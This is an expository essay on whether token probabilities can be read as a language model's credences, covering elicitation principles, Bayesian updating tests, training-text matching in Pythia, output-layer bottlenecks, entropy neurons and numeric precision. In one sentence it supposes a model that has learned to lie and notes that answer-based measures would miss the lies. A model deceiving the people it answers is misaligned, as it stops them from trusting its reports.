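1. A method gives evidence of credences only if something makes its results follow them.
2. When a model writes "75%", it samples that number from several it could have written, so one report can miss the credence by chance.
3. Repeated sampling gives a distribution of answers, but this depends on the user's choice of temperature and sampling method. A temperature of 1 and sampling from the full distribution avoid the distortion, but nobody has explained why the frequencies should match the model's credences.
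4. Output probabilities need a principle that links tokens to propositions, and every principle proposed so far fails.
5. Researchers mainly rely on these three methods, so their statements about models' credences may be generally false.

The second step is the least worrying, because random error affects most measurements and is usually a reason to take more of them. That step also doesn't apply to token probabilities, which a program can read without sampling. The fourth step matters most for token probabilities.

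Keeling and Street consider three principles for deriving a model's credence in a proposition from its token probabilities. The first equates credence with the probability of "Yes", which ignores words such as "sure" and "absolutely". The second adds those words, but irrelevant replies such as "triangle" also have some probability, so the totals for yes and no don't add up to 1. The third, the formula of the Minimal Assent Connection, divides the total for yes by the total for yes and no together. They reject it because it ignores "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the proposition.

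The effect of leaving out hedged answers depends on how often the model hedges. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70, "No" 0.18 and "Probably" 0.12, the formula gives 0.80. Counting "Probably" as 60% confidence would give 0.77, and counting it as 90% would give 0.81, so leaving it out makes little difference. But a model that hedges more might give 0.15 to "Yes", 0.05 to "No" and 0.80 to "Probably not". The formula would then give a credence of 0.75 in a claim to which the model would usually answer "Probably not".

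Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies because they want to ask whether a model's hedges match its credence, and that comparison would be circular if the hedges helped determine the credence. This is a good reason to keep the two separate, but the cautious assistant's credence is then computed from only a fifth of the probability.

Keeling and Street's other objection is that the probability can depend on how the question is worded. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities, and a principle that uses only one of these prompts favors it arbitrarily. Averaging over many wordings might help, but Keeling and Street say that someone would first have to explain why the average should reveal the credence.

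### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a representation inside a language model as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein focus on internal representations because researchers have much less behavior to study in models than in people, but have complete access to models' internal states. The conditions are still a useful check on token probabilities.

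Accuracy means that a model's beliefs should be mostly right on subjects we would expect it to know. For credences, it means a good score on a proper scoring rule. Base models' probabilities do well on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. But accuracy on one set of questions is weak evidence of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe, a small separate model that predicts from hidden states whether a sentence is true. On a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% after they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

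Coherence requires consistent answers across rewordings and logical combinations of sentences. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this requirement by describing a model's beliefs as a single probability measure P over a set Ω of possible states of the world. A question x corresponds to a function A that gives the answer to x in each state, and the model's credence in answer y is P(A = y).

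Suppose a model asked for the release year of *Fight Club* gives 1998, 1999 and 2000 probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If these are degrees of belief, the model must also give a probability of 0.9 to "yes" when asked whether the film came out before 2000, because both questions concern the same states of the world. The softmax doesn't enforce this. The model computes a separate distribution for each prompt, and the two are consistent only if training has made them so.

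Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across different subjects. The Minimal Assent Connection applies the same question and formula to everything, but uniformity also requires the resulting numbers to be equally trustworthy about, say, cities and medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence against uniformity in models' internal representations. Earlier researchers found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities in a model's internal space can depend on whether the statements are phrased positively or negatively.

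Token probabilities have the most trouble meeting the use requirement, under which a model must rely on its beliefs to decide what to output. A token probability is itself the output. If the model samples "Yes" at a probability of 0.9, the next step receives the word "Yes" but not the 0.9. Later positions can still draw on the hidden states that produced the 0.9, so those states could guide what follows. The probability itself is at best a measurement of such a state.

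Researchers can test this reading. In experiments that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, researchers changed the internal states that seemed to mark a statement as true or false, then checked the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If these changes consistently make the answers worse, the model was probably using those states.

### How confidence responds to evidence

A credence should also change with the evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tests this with question answering and finds that confidence and accuracy are high when the prompt includes evidence that fits the question, and that confidence is low when the evidence is irrelevant. The first result is what one would expect of a credence. The second is harder to interpret. Irrelevant evidence should not change a credence, so low confidence is a failure only if confidence was higher without the irrelevant passage.

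A more exact test uses Bayes' theorem, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, calculated all these quantities from the token probabilities of base models. In one example, the two hypotheses are that a speaker's favorite author is Shakespeare and that it is Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers.

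The expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which comes from texts that name the author first. The observed update is the change in the log odds of the two names when the evidence comes first. Imran and colleagues computed both for 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and conversation history in ten categories. They call the correlation between the two the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC). The results for the largest listed model in each family were:

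| Model family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Update gradient | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between the BCC and the logarithm of model size. But all the models updated too little. The gradient, which is the slope of observed updates against expected ones, should be 1. If the evidence is eight times as probable for a fan of Austen, even odds should become 8 to 1, a credence of 0.89. With Llama 3's gradient, they would typically become only about 2.6 to 1, or 0.72. A correlation doesn't detect this, since it would still be 1 if every update were half the right size.

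The BCC also does not measure whether the model is right about authors. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the measure to stated beliefs and to beliefs that a probe reads from hidden states, and stresses that the BCC measures only self-consistency.

Imran and colleagues test whether a model's probabilities satisfy Bayes' theorem across two orders of text, one that gives a person's favorite author before the evidence and one that gives it after. The rules of probability guarantee that the theorem holds for words in a fixed order, but not across different orders. People may write the two versions with frequencies that don't satisfy the theorem, so a model that predicted human writing perfectly could fail the test. Still, an opinion about someone's favorite author shouldn't depend on which sentence comes first, so failing is evidence against treating the probabilities as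 credences. Imran and colleagues say it is unclear whether token probabilities are a good proxy for the beliefs that guide a model's actions.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) address the problem of wording by using many prompts. They test whether one hidden number, z, can predict a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. Three prompts ask how likely something is, and 13 ask for a decision. The study uses 500 cases each from kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and predictions of social science experiments.

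For each yes-or-no decision j, the statistical model is

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z). A higher z must therefore always make "yes" more likely. This restriction matters, because with an arbitrary formula a single number could encode any pattern of behavior. Smolin and Wilder estimate z from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the others.

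For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of outcomes correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they also responded differently to equivalent instructions. Some prompts told the model to act if the probability was above one third, others said that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and others offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. These all imply the same threshold, but weaker models often required a higher probability before accepting the bet. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models compared in this test, these differences were largely absent.

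This is good evidence that belief is a useful description of capable models, and it partly answers Keeling and Street's demand for a justification. A number inferred from many prompts can reasonably be called a belief if it predicts what the model does elsewhere. The evidence is less informative about token probabilities, because Smolin and Wilder used sampled answers and never examined logprobs. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. So far, this makes the case that stated probabilities measure belief stronger than the case for the probability of "Yes".

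They had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. A token probability always depends on the text so far, so it could at most be the credence of the model in that particular conversation, rather than of the model in general.

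### What would support the identification

Researchers could use Smolin and Wilder's cases to test whether the Minimal Assent Connection gives a model's credence. They would compute it for each case and check how well it predicts the model's decisions. The case for calling it a credence would be strong if it predicted the decisions about as well as z does, stayed nearly the same across rewordings, and changed along with the decisions when researchers altered the model's internal states. But suppose a model accepted the *Fight Club* bet under both wordings, although the formula gave 0.90 for one and 0.75 for the other. Accepting the bet requires a credence above 0.8, so 0.75 could not be the credence behind that choice unless the model was ignoring the stakes.

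A score can be useful without passing any of these tests. In the earlier example, a lookup table that gives 0.9 to questions about large countries and 0.5 to questions about small ones is calibrated and helps to find errors, but it contains no information about what the model believes. A real degree of belief can also be useless for finding errors, as when someone is certain of a wrong date.

Whether a token probability is a credence therefore makes little difference to deciding which answers to check. It does matter for detecting lies, because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes. The Minimal Assent Connection can't help detect them. Hofweber and colleagues describe it as a measure of revealed belief, inferred from the model's answers, so it would treat a model that had learned to lie as believing its own lies.

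## How closely trained models match their training text

The first two views lead to different predictions, which researchers can test without deciding whether models have beliefs. On the first view, a well-trained model's token probabilities should be close to the frequencies in its training text, while on the second they should differ from those frequencies in many contexts, however long the model trains. Nobody knows the true distribution of natural language, but the training text is finite, so a program can count what follows each string in it.

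### Counting what comes next

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, made this comparison for Pythia, a family of open models whose training text, a collection called the Pile, is public. The empirical next-token distribution of a string s gives each token v its share of the continuations:

p(v | s) = count(s followed by v) / count(s)

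A model that could output any distribution for any string would minimize its training loss by reproducing these shares exactly. Izzo counted the continuations with a suffix array, an index that finds every occurrence of a string without scanning the whole text.

The comparison uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵥ |p(v) − q(v)|

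The total variation distance between two next-token distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. If a string continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and a model gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1. The total probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens differ by at most this distance.

The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The developers incorrectly set the initial weights of the two largest, so those models may have trained less well than they should have.

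We would learn little from a random sample of positions in the training text. Most strings of 20 or more tokens occur only once, so their empirical distribution gives a probability of 1 to the single token that followed. Pythia reads windows of 2,048 tokens, so at most about 1% of randomly chosen inputs would be short enough to avoid this. Izzo therefore drew a stratified sample of 83,963 strings, grouping strings by length (1 to 64 tokens) and number of occurrences (one to over a million), then taking similar numbers from each combination where enough existed. This sample is much more varied than a random one, but percentages measured on it do not estimate percentages for ordinary text.

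### Good matches, bad matches and rare strings

For 20% of the strings, the distance between model and text was at most 0.0056, which is nearly a perfect match. The match generally improved with model size and training. Many of the best-matched strings are templates or computer code. One ends in a line that contains only "A:" and introduces an answer. This string occurs 7.2 million times, and the next token is almost always the same.

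A string like that is easy to match, so a piece of markup for table footnotes, whose continuation varies, is more informative. It occurs 5.4 million times, and the entropy of the next token in the text is 0.52 nats, about the same as for a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 78% and 22%. Pythia-12B's prediction has an entropy of 0.53 nats, and the distance is only 0.01. The model has learned the proportions, as expected under the first view.

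The other 80% of the strings include a long tail of mismatches, with a cluster near the maximum distance of 1. The medians for Pythia-12B show how the two ends differ:

| Median | Best-matched tenth | All strings | Worst-matched tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in the Pile | 22,009 | 3,573 | 2 |
| Entropy in the text (nats) | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Entropy of the model (nats) | 0.0007 | 2.51 | 4.52 |

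An entropy of 4.52 nats corresponds to an even choice among about 90 tokens. When the model misses the text frequencies badly, it therefore usually spreads its probability widely rather than confidently predicting a wrong token. This gives some support to using entropy as a warning.

The typical string in the worst tenth occurs only twice, so many of these mismatches aren't errors. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" ends a string that occurs once. The empirical distribution gives a probability of 1 to the word that came next, while Pythia-12B spreads its probability about as widely as an even choice among 470 tokens. The distance between the two distributions rounds to 1.00, but the model's prediction is more sensible because the phrase could continue in hundreds of ways.

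Even a perfect model would do badly on this measure. Suppose a phrase has 100 equally likely continuations and occurs once in the training text. The continuation that appears there has an observed frequency of 1, so a model that gives it the correct probability of 0.01 is at a distance of 0.99. The model could reduce its training loss by memorizing that continuation, but its predictions on new text would get worse.

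Other rare strings show that the models generalize. Some strings from error reports and numbered lists occur only a few times, but the models give their observed continuations a moderate or high probability. The models probably haven't memorized these strings, since similar strings elsewhere in the text make the continuations predictable.

### Frequent strings with many continuations

Small counts can't explain every mismatch. The Java code "@Expose private String" occurs 14,151 times in the training text, followed by a variable name. Programmers choose many names, so the entropy of the next token in the text is 5.74 nats, equivalent to about 310 equally likely tokens. If the model had the right probabilities, chance variation in 14,151 draws from 310 equally likely tokens would produce a distance of only about 0.06. The distance for Pythia-12B is 0.79. The model's prediction has an entropy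 of 6.91 nats, equivalent to about 1,000 equally likely tokens, so it spreads probability too widely.

For the roughly 36,000 strings in the sample with at least 10,000 occurrences, Izzo compared the entropy of each string's continuations in the text with the distance between those continuations and Pythia-12B's predictions. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and has a maximum of 1, was +0.81. The model tended to match a frequent string's continuations less closely when they were more evenly spread, as Zucchet and colleagues also found in artificial text.

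Part of the correlation could come from measuring error in probabilities, rather than from models having a special difficulty with ambiguity. Suppose the difference between the logits of two tokens is always wrong by 0.5. This error changes true probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 by less than 0.001, but it changes 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.62 and 0.38, a distance of 0.12. Logit errors of the same size everywhere would therefore produce larger distances for ambiguous strings. The errors in probability would still matter to someone who reads the probabilities as frequencies.

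Short strings also make the comparison difficult for the model. In training, Pythia predicts each token from everything before it in the window, and "@Expose private String" usually comes after a page of other code. With 14,151 occurrences and 2,049-token windows, the string would appear at the start of a window only about seven times. But Izzo gives the model the string alone and compares its prediction with an average over all 14,151 occurrences. To match that average, the prediction would have to account for all the programs that might have come before the string.

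Izzo checked whether position matters by counting only strings at the start of a window, one token later, or 1,024 tokens later. The distances were nearly identical. This shows that the model hasn't simply memorized what followed strings at the start of windows, but not that it can average correctly over missing text.

The model does better on longer strings, perhaps because they leave less uncertainty about what comes next. Among frequent strings with high entropy, the correlation between length and distance was −0.70. Izzo suggests instead that a longer input may let a transformer express more distributions. The data fit both explanations.

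### A fit limited only by rank

The rank theorem implies that an output layer with too few dimensions must get some distributions wrong, so rank is an obvious possible cause of mismatches with the training text. Izzo tested this by removing every other limit on the fit. Each of the 83,963 strings and each token in the vocabulary got its own vector of 2,560 numbers, matching the hidden size of Pythia-2.8B. The procedure then adjusted all of these numbers directly to make the softmax outputs match the text as closely as possible, so no network had to compute the vectors from the strings.

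This fit matched the text far more closely than any of the trained models did, including Pythia-12B at the end of training. Rank alone therefore doesn't explain Pythia-2.8B's mismatches, at least for these strings. If it did, no set of vectors of this length could have avoided them.

Izzo cautions that the matrix in this test has to work for only about 84,000 strings, whereas a Pythia model's output matrix has to work for all of the roughly 300 billion predictions the model makes during training. The strings occur about 254 billion times in total in the Pile, so the test still draws on a lot of text. It is still unknown whether a rank of 2,560 would be enough for a much larger set of strings.

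The fit also had many adjustable numbers, about 215 million in the vectors for the strings alone. Half of the strings have an entropy of 0.24 nats or less in the text, so a single token has more than 90% of the probability. The earlier results on top tokens already implied that such cases need few dimensions. A harder test would use only frequent strings with many likely continuations, where the trained models do worst.

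Chance accounts for some of the remaining mismatch. The PolyPythias project trained models of the same size several times, with different initial weights and a different order of the text. At 70 million parameters, two runs differed from each other more, on average, than a model differed from the text. For the two larger models in this comparison, the runs were closer to each other than to the text. Runs of the larger models therefore share many errors, which averaging would not remove. Many of the strings in the worst-matched tenth also stay there from one checkpoint to the next. Something systematic in training or in the layers below the output must therefore contribute to the mismatch.

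### How the output layer compresses feedback

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer causes trouble during training even when it could express the right answer. Training changes each weight according to the gradient, a list of slopes that show how the loss would respond to small changes. For the logits, the gradient g consists of the slopes given earlier, one per token in the vocabulary: the token's probability, minus 1 if that token came next. The layers below receive it only as

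Wᵀg

which has one entry per hidden dimension. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096 would reduce 49,152 numbers to 4,096.

The earlier example of three tokens on a line shows how feedback about an error can be lost. The tokens' weights are 1, 0 and −1, their true probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the model gives each of them 1/3. The average gradient for the logits is then 0.133, −0.267 and 0.133. Multiplying by the weights and adding gives 0.133 + 0 − 0.133 = 0, so the layers below receive no feedback, although the middle token's probability is far too low.

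Godey and Artzi split the logit gradient into a part that passes through the output layer and a part that is lost there. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, the lost part was about 95–99% as long as the whole gradient. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up, and the surviving part has between √(1 − 0.99²) = 0.14 and √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31 of the original length, rather than 1–5% of it. This agrees with the cosine similarity between the surviving part and the whole gradient, which was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

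How much of the gradient is lost depends mainly on the shape of the output matrix. In their work on copying, Godey and Artzi report that a random matrix of the same shape would lose about as much. A matrix aligned with the gradient's strongest directions could in principle keep far more, since fewer than 1,000 directions contain about 70% of the gradient in Pythia-1B.

Whether the lost part would have been useful is less clear. As long as the output matrix stays fixed, no change in the hidden state can move the logits in the lost directions, so that feedback couldn't improve the layers below. In the example on the line, the hidden state is already the best possible. The full gradient also reaches the output matrix, because the update to each token's row is that token's entry in g multiplied by the hidden state. Evidence that the bottleneck is harmful therefore has to come from experiments.

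### Experiments on the bottleneck

Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each on 11 billion tokens of text. All had the same layers and a hidden size of 4,096, but the output matrix was a product of two smaller matrices, which limited its rank to a chosen value. These are the average scores on six question-answering and reasoning tests:

| Rank of the output matrix | Average score (%) |
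|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0 |
| 64 | 45.2 |
| 128 | 46.3 |
| 256 | 49.1 |
| 512 | 49.2 |
| 1,024 | 50.4 |
| 2,048 | 50.5 |
| 4,096 | 50.8 |

The model with the highest rank reached the lowest-rank model's final loss about 16 times faster, after only 700 million tokens. Most of the improvement came below a rank of 256, and the last doubling of the rank added only 0.3 points. This experiment also can't separate the two explanations, because a lower rank limits both the distributions a model can express and the feedback that reaches its layers.

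Tests on an artificial language called SpamLang come closer to separating them. Each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol, so everything after the first symbol is certain. Two hidden dimensions are enough to express this pattern for a vocabulary of any size, and Godey and Artzi's models had 576. The models learned the language easily when the vocabulary was small but had more difficulty as it grew. With 131,072 symbols, none of the learning rates Godey and Artzi tried worked properly. One model repeated the symbol for a few steps and then began producing others.

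The larger vocabularies also gave the models fewer examples of each symbol. Godey and Artzi note that each symbol still appeared about 300 times, but the sequences were 64 tokens long, so those appearances came from only about five sequences, compared with about 625 per symbol when there were 1,024 symbols. SpamLang shows that models can fail to learn something they can express, but the cause could be the small number of examples as well as the compressed feedback.

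Their follow-up models have a second output route, which points to an earlier position in the context and copies the token found there. These models solved SpamLang with vocabularies of up to 512,000 symbols, where an ordinary model reached 34% accuracy. That is unsurprising, since SpamLang consists entirely of copying. Two tests on ordinary text are more informative:

- The copying route lowered the loss of a 135-million-parameter model by 0.031 nats per token. When Godey and Artzi let the route affect the output but blocked its feedback to the layers below, the improvement was only 0.008 nats.
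- In models that read text as single bytes, the vocabulary has 257 entries, fewer than the 576 hidden dimensions, so the bottleneck disappears. There the copying route brought no improvement.

Both results fit the gradient explanation, but each comparison used only one training run per model. Blocking the feedback also stops the layers below from learning features that help with copying. This could make the new route less useful even if the ordinary feedback were adequate.

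In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) tried to isolate the feedback more directly by keeping the ordinary logits and the exact update to the output matrix, and reducing only the rank of the gradient passed to the layers below. Murugan confirmed that the output layer strongly compresses the gradient but found no clear evidence that this harms training. The part of the gradient that doesn't reach the lower layers still helps train the output matrix, and removing that contribution did harm training. The compression is therefore well established, but its effect on token probabilities is still unclear.

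### Neurons that flatten the distribution

Earlier work found that models also control their confidence using directions in the hidden state that the output layer barely reads. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied "entropy neurons", which Katz and Belinkov noticed in GPT-2 in 2023 and Gurnee and colleagues named in 2024. These neurons have large weights but write mostly in those directions. They affect the probabilities through layer normalization, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size just before the output layer.

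Suppose the toy hidden state (2, 1) has a third coordinate that the output layer ignores, and that normalization always rescales the vector to a length of √5. When the third coordinate is 0, the logits are 2, 1 and 0. If an entropy neuron sets it to √15, the vector becomes twice as long, so normalization halves every coordinate. The logits are then 1, 0.5 and 0, the same as at a temperature of 2, and the probability of "Canberra" falls from 0.665 to 0.506.

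In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the hidden state have almost no direct effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model repeated passages, which normally make a model very confident about the second copy. When they capped one entropy neuron at its average value from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

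Unlike a temperature that a user sets, this rescaling is learned and depends on the context. It hedges against confident mistakes, which is a reason not to treat every unread direction in the hidden state as a defect. Stolfo and colleagues found another group of neurons that move the output toward or away from the overall token frequencies in the training text. Pythia-410M's predictions were closer to those frequencies when its entropy was high. Falling back on these frequencies could help explain why Pythia spreads its probability so widely after unfamiliar strings, but Izzo did not test this.

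Follow-up studies found small effects or raised doubts about how general the mechanism is. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models false statements such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese" and asked them to complete the same sentence again. When the researchers fixed the entropy neurons in the model Phi-1.5 at their average values, only 0.4% of its answers from memory switched to the false statement (for example, from "English" to "Japanese"), compared with 0.2% when they fixed random neurons. *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that Stolfo and colleagues tested the link between repetition and entropy neurons only on exact repeats. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base and post-trained models, so these neurons probably don't explain why the two differ in confidence.

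### Separating rank, training and noise

Artificial languages allow a cleaner test than natural text because researchers know the true probabilities. In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) generated 2,100 small random languages, controlling their ranks, and trained about 15,000 transformers and 15,000 recurrent networks on samples from them. The mismatch between the models' probabilities and the true ones grew with the rank of the language and shrank with the hidden size, consistent with the rank theorem. It also shrank as entropy rose, the opposite of Izzo's finding for frequent strings.

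The difference may come from the size of the vocabulary. These languages had at most 16 symbols, and a network can spread probability almost evenly over all of them by making the logits nearly equal. To predict variable names in Java, a network has to pick out hundreds of tokens from tens of thousands. The experiment also doesn't isolate the output layer, because changing the hidden size changes the rest of the network too.

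A decisive experiment would use an artificial language with tens of thousands of tokens, known probabilities, and a rank that researchers could set above or below the hidden size. After training a model on it, they would measure how far the loss exceeds the lowest possible value in three cases:

1. They fit both the output matrix and the hidden states freely, as Izzo did, with only the rank fixed.
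2. They keep the trained output matrix and fit only the hidden states.
3. They use the trained model as it is.

If the excess losses were 0.02, 0.05 and 0.15 nats, rank would account for 0.02 nats, the trained output matrix for another 0.03, and the layers below it for the remaining 0.10. The second fit is straightforward to compute because, with the output matrix fixed, the loss is a convex function of the hidden state, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

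To measure noise, the researchers would repeat the training with different initial weights and text orders. Variation among these runs would show how much the results depend on those two factors. The researchers would also train on the full true distributions instead of single sampled tokens, as Zucchet and colleagues did. Any excess loss that then disappeared would be due to sampling noise.

Testing the gradient bottleneck would require changing the feedback without changing what the model can express. Murugan's method does this by narrowing the feedback. Researchers could also enrich it by adding a second, wider output layer that sends feedback to the layers below during training, then discarding that layer afterward. If compressed feedback is a major cause of the mismatch, narrowing the feedback should increase the excess loss and enriching it should reduce the excess loss.

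Researchers could already do part of this with natural text, because Pythia's weights are public. They could keep Pythia-2.8B's output matrix and fit new hidden states to Izzo's 83,963 strings. If the fit were close, most of the mismatch on those strings would come from the layers below. If it were poor, much of the mismatch would come from the trained output matrix, even though a better matrix of the same rank exists.

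## What number formats and quantization do to the probabilities

A model's probabilities depend partly on how the computer rounds numbers and the order in which it adds them. The comparison of Pythia with its training text left out this variation by treating each model as having one fixed set of probabilities. The same weights can give "Canberra" slightly different probabilities on two servers, or on one server under different loads. These differences are clearly architectural artifacts. Most are tiny, but they can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. Storing the weights with fewer bits is a bigger change, which can also damage information stored in the model.

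### Steps of an eighth

A computer stores a number such as a logit in a binary form of scientific notation. The exponent picks out a power of two, and the fraction gives the position between that power of two and the next. The common formats differ in how many binary digits they use for each part:

| Format | Exponent digits | Fraction digits | Largest rounding error | Step between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
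| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.000006% | 0.000002 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.05% | 0.016 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 4 | 3 | 6% | 2 |

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number. BF16 covers about the same range as FP32 but has coarser steps than FP16, which can't store a number above 65,504.

BF16's seven fraction bits divide the range between one power of two and the next into 2⁷ = 128 equal steps, so its values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Suppose two tokens have logits of 20.03 and 20.05, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Their exact probabilities are 49.5% and 50.5%, but in BF16 both logits round to 20 and the tokens tie at 50%. If a slight error elsewhere in the computation pushes one logit up to 20.125, the next BF16 value, that token's probability jumps to 53.1%. No probability between 50% and 53.1% is possible while both logits stay between 16 and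 32. Between 32 and 64, the steps are twice as large, and a one-step difference raises the probability from 50% to 56.2%.

Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability in exact arithmetic, but it can in BF16. Near 2, BF16 values are about 0.016 apart, so logits of 2.03 and 2.05 stay distinct. Adding 18 to both makes them round to 20, because values there are 0.125 apart, and the two tokens then get equal probabilities.

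Steps of this size show up in real outputs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compared two runs of the same model on the same question that produced identical text up to one word. At that word, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. The natural logarithm of 49.75/43.91 is 0.125, so the two words were one BF16 step apart in the first run and practically tied in the second.

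### Why the order of addition matters

The two runs differed because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where the first value above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

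A logit is a sum of thousands of products, and so are the numbers in every layer below it. Graphics processors (GPUs) split these sums into parts and add the parts in parallel. The split can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of requests in the same batch, none of which a user normally controls.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16, on three kinds of Nvidia GPU and one Huawei processor. They batched each test question with other, randomly chosen questions and repeated each setting 50 times, varying the other questions. They compared probabilities only up to the first token at which any run diverged, so the preceding text was identical across runs.

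About 90% of the recorded probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. However, these were the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step, and most of those are near zero. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more. The variation grew with batch size but was similar across models, processors and model sizes from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

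The noise in the logits was about the same everywhere, so the softmax explains the pattern. If a token's logit changes by a small amount δ, its probability changes by about

p(1 − p) · δ

With δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.025, 0.9 by 0.009, and 0.99 by 0.001. A very high probability is therefore numerically stable even when it is wrong.

A token's logprob, by contrast, changes by about (1 − p) · δ when its logit changes by δ. If a token has a probability of 0.001, a logit change of 0.1 changes its logprob by nearly 0.1 and its probability by about 10% of its value. Scores that add up logprobs over a long answer can therefore pick up noise from unlikely tokens, even though those tokens' probabilities barely change in absolute terms.

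### One set of weights, several sets of probabilities

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, changed one part of the setup at a time. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 questions from TruthfulQA and recorded the full probability distribution for the first token of each answer. The table compares four settings with FP32. The second column shows the largest change in any logit, averaged over questions. The next two use the total variation distance, which is an upper bound on the change in any token's probability.

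| Setting | Largest logit change | Mean distance | Distance at 95th percentile | Top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.033 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.6% |
| BF16 | 0.257 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 1.8% |
| FP8 weights, BF16 arithmetic | 0.974 | 0.036 | 0.120 | 4.4% |
| BF16, unfused attention | 2.067 | 0.071 | 0.261 | 7.4% |

The errors in BF16 are about eight times those in FP16, as expected with three fewer fraction bits. The errors in the last row come from "unfused" attention, which follows the textbook steps and rounds its intermediate results to BF16, whereas the usual fused programs keep them in FP32 until the end. The two methods are mathematically the same. When Wu and Xu ran both in FP32, no logit differed by more than about a ten-thousandth on average, and the top token never changed. In BF16, the choice between them had a larger effect than rounding every weight to FP8.

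Changing only the batch size from 1 to 50 in BF16 gave a mean distance of 0.011 and changed the top token on 1% of questions, about the same effect as moving from FP32 to BF16. But in reruns of 25 questions under identical conditions, every setting reproduced its own logits exactly. The variation comes from changing conditions, so repeating a request on an otherwise idle machine will not reveal it.

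Almost all the changes in the top token happened at near-ties. The two highest logits were less than 0.25 apart on 39 of the 500 questions, and every change under FP16 and fused BF16 was on one of those 39. With FP8 weights, the top token also changed at larger gaps, but never at gaps of 1 or more. Wu and Xu prove that the top token can't change if the gap exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest logit errors.

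These results come from one model and one token per question, and the FP8 test rounded only the weights. Real FP8 systems often do the arithmetic in FP8 too, which could add error.

### From one token to a different answer

A changed token alters the context for everything after it, so long answers magnify these effects. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of diverging somewhere.

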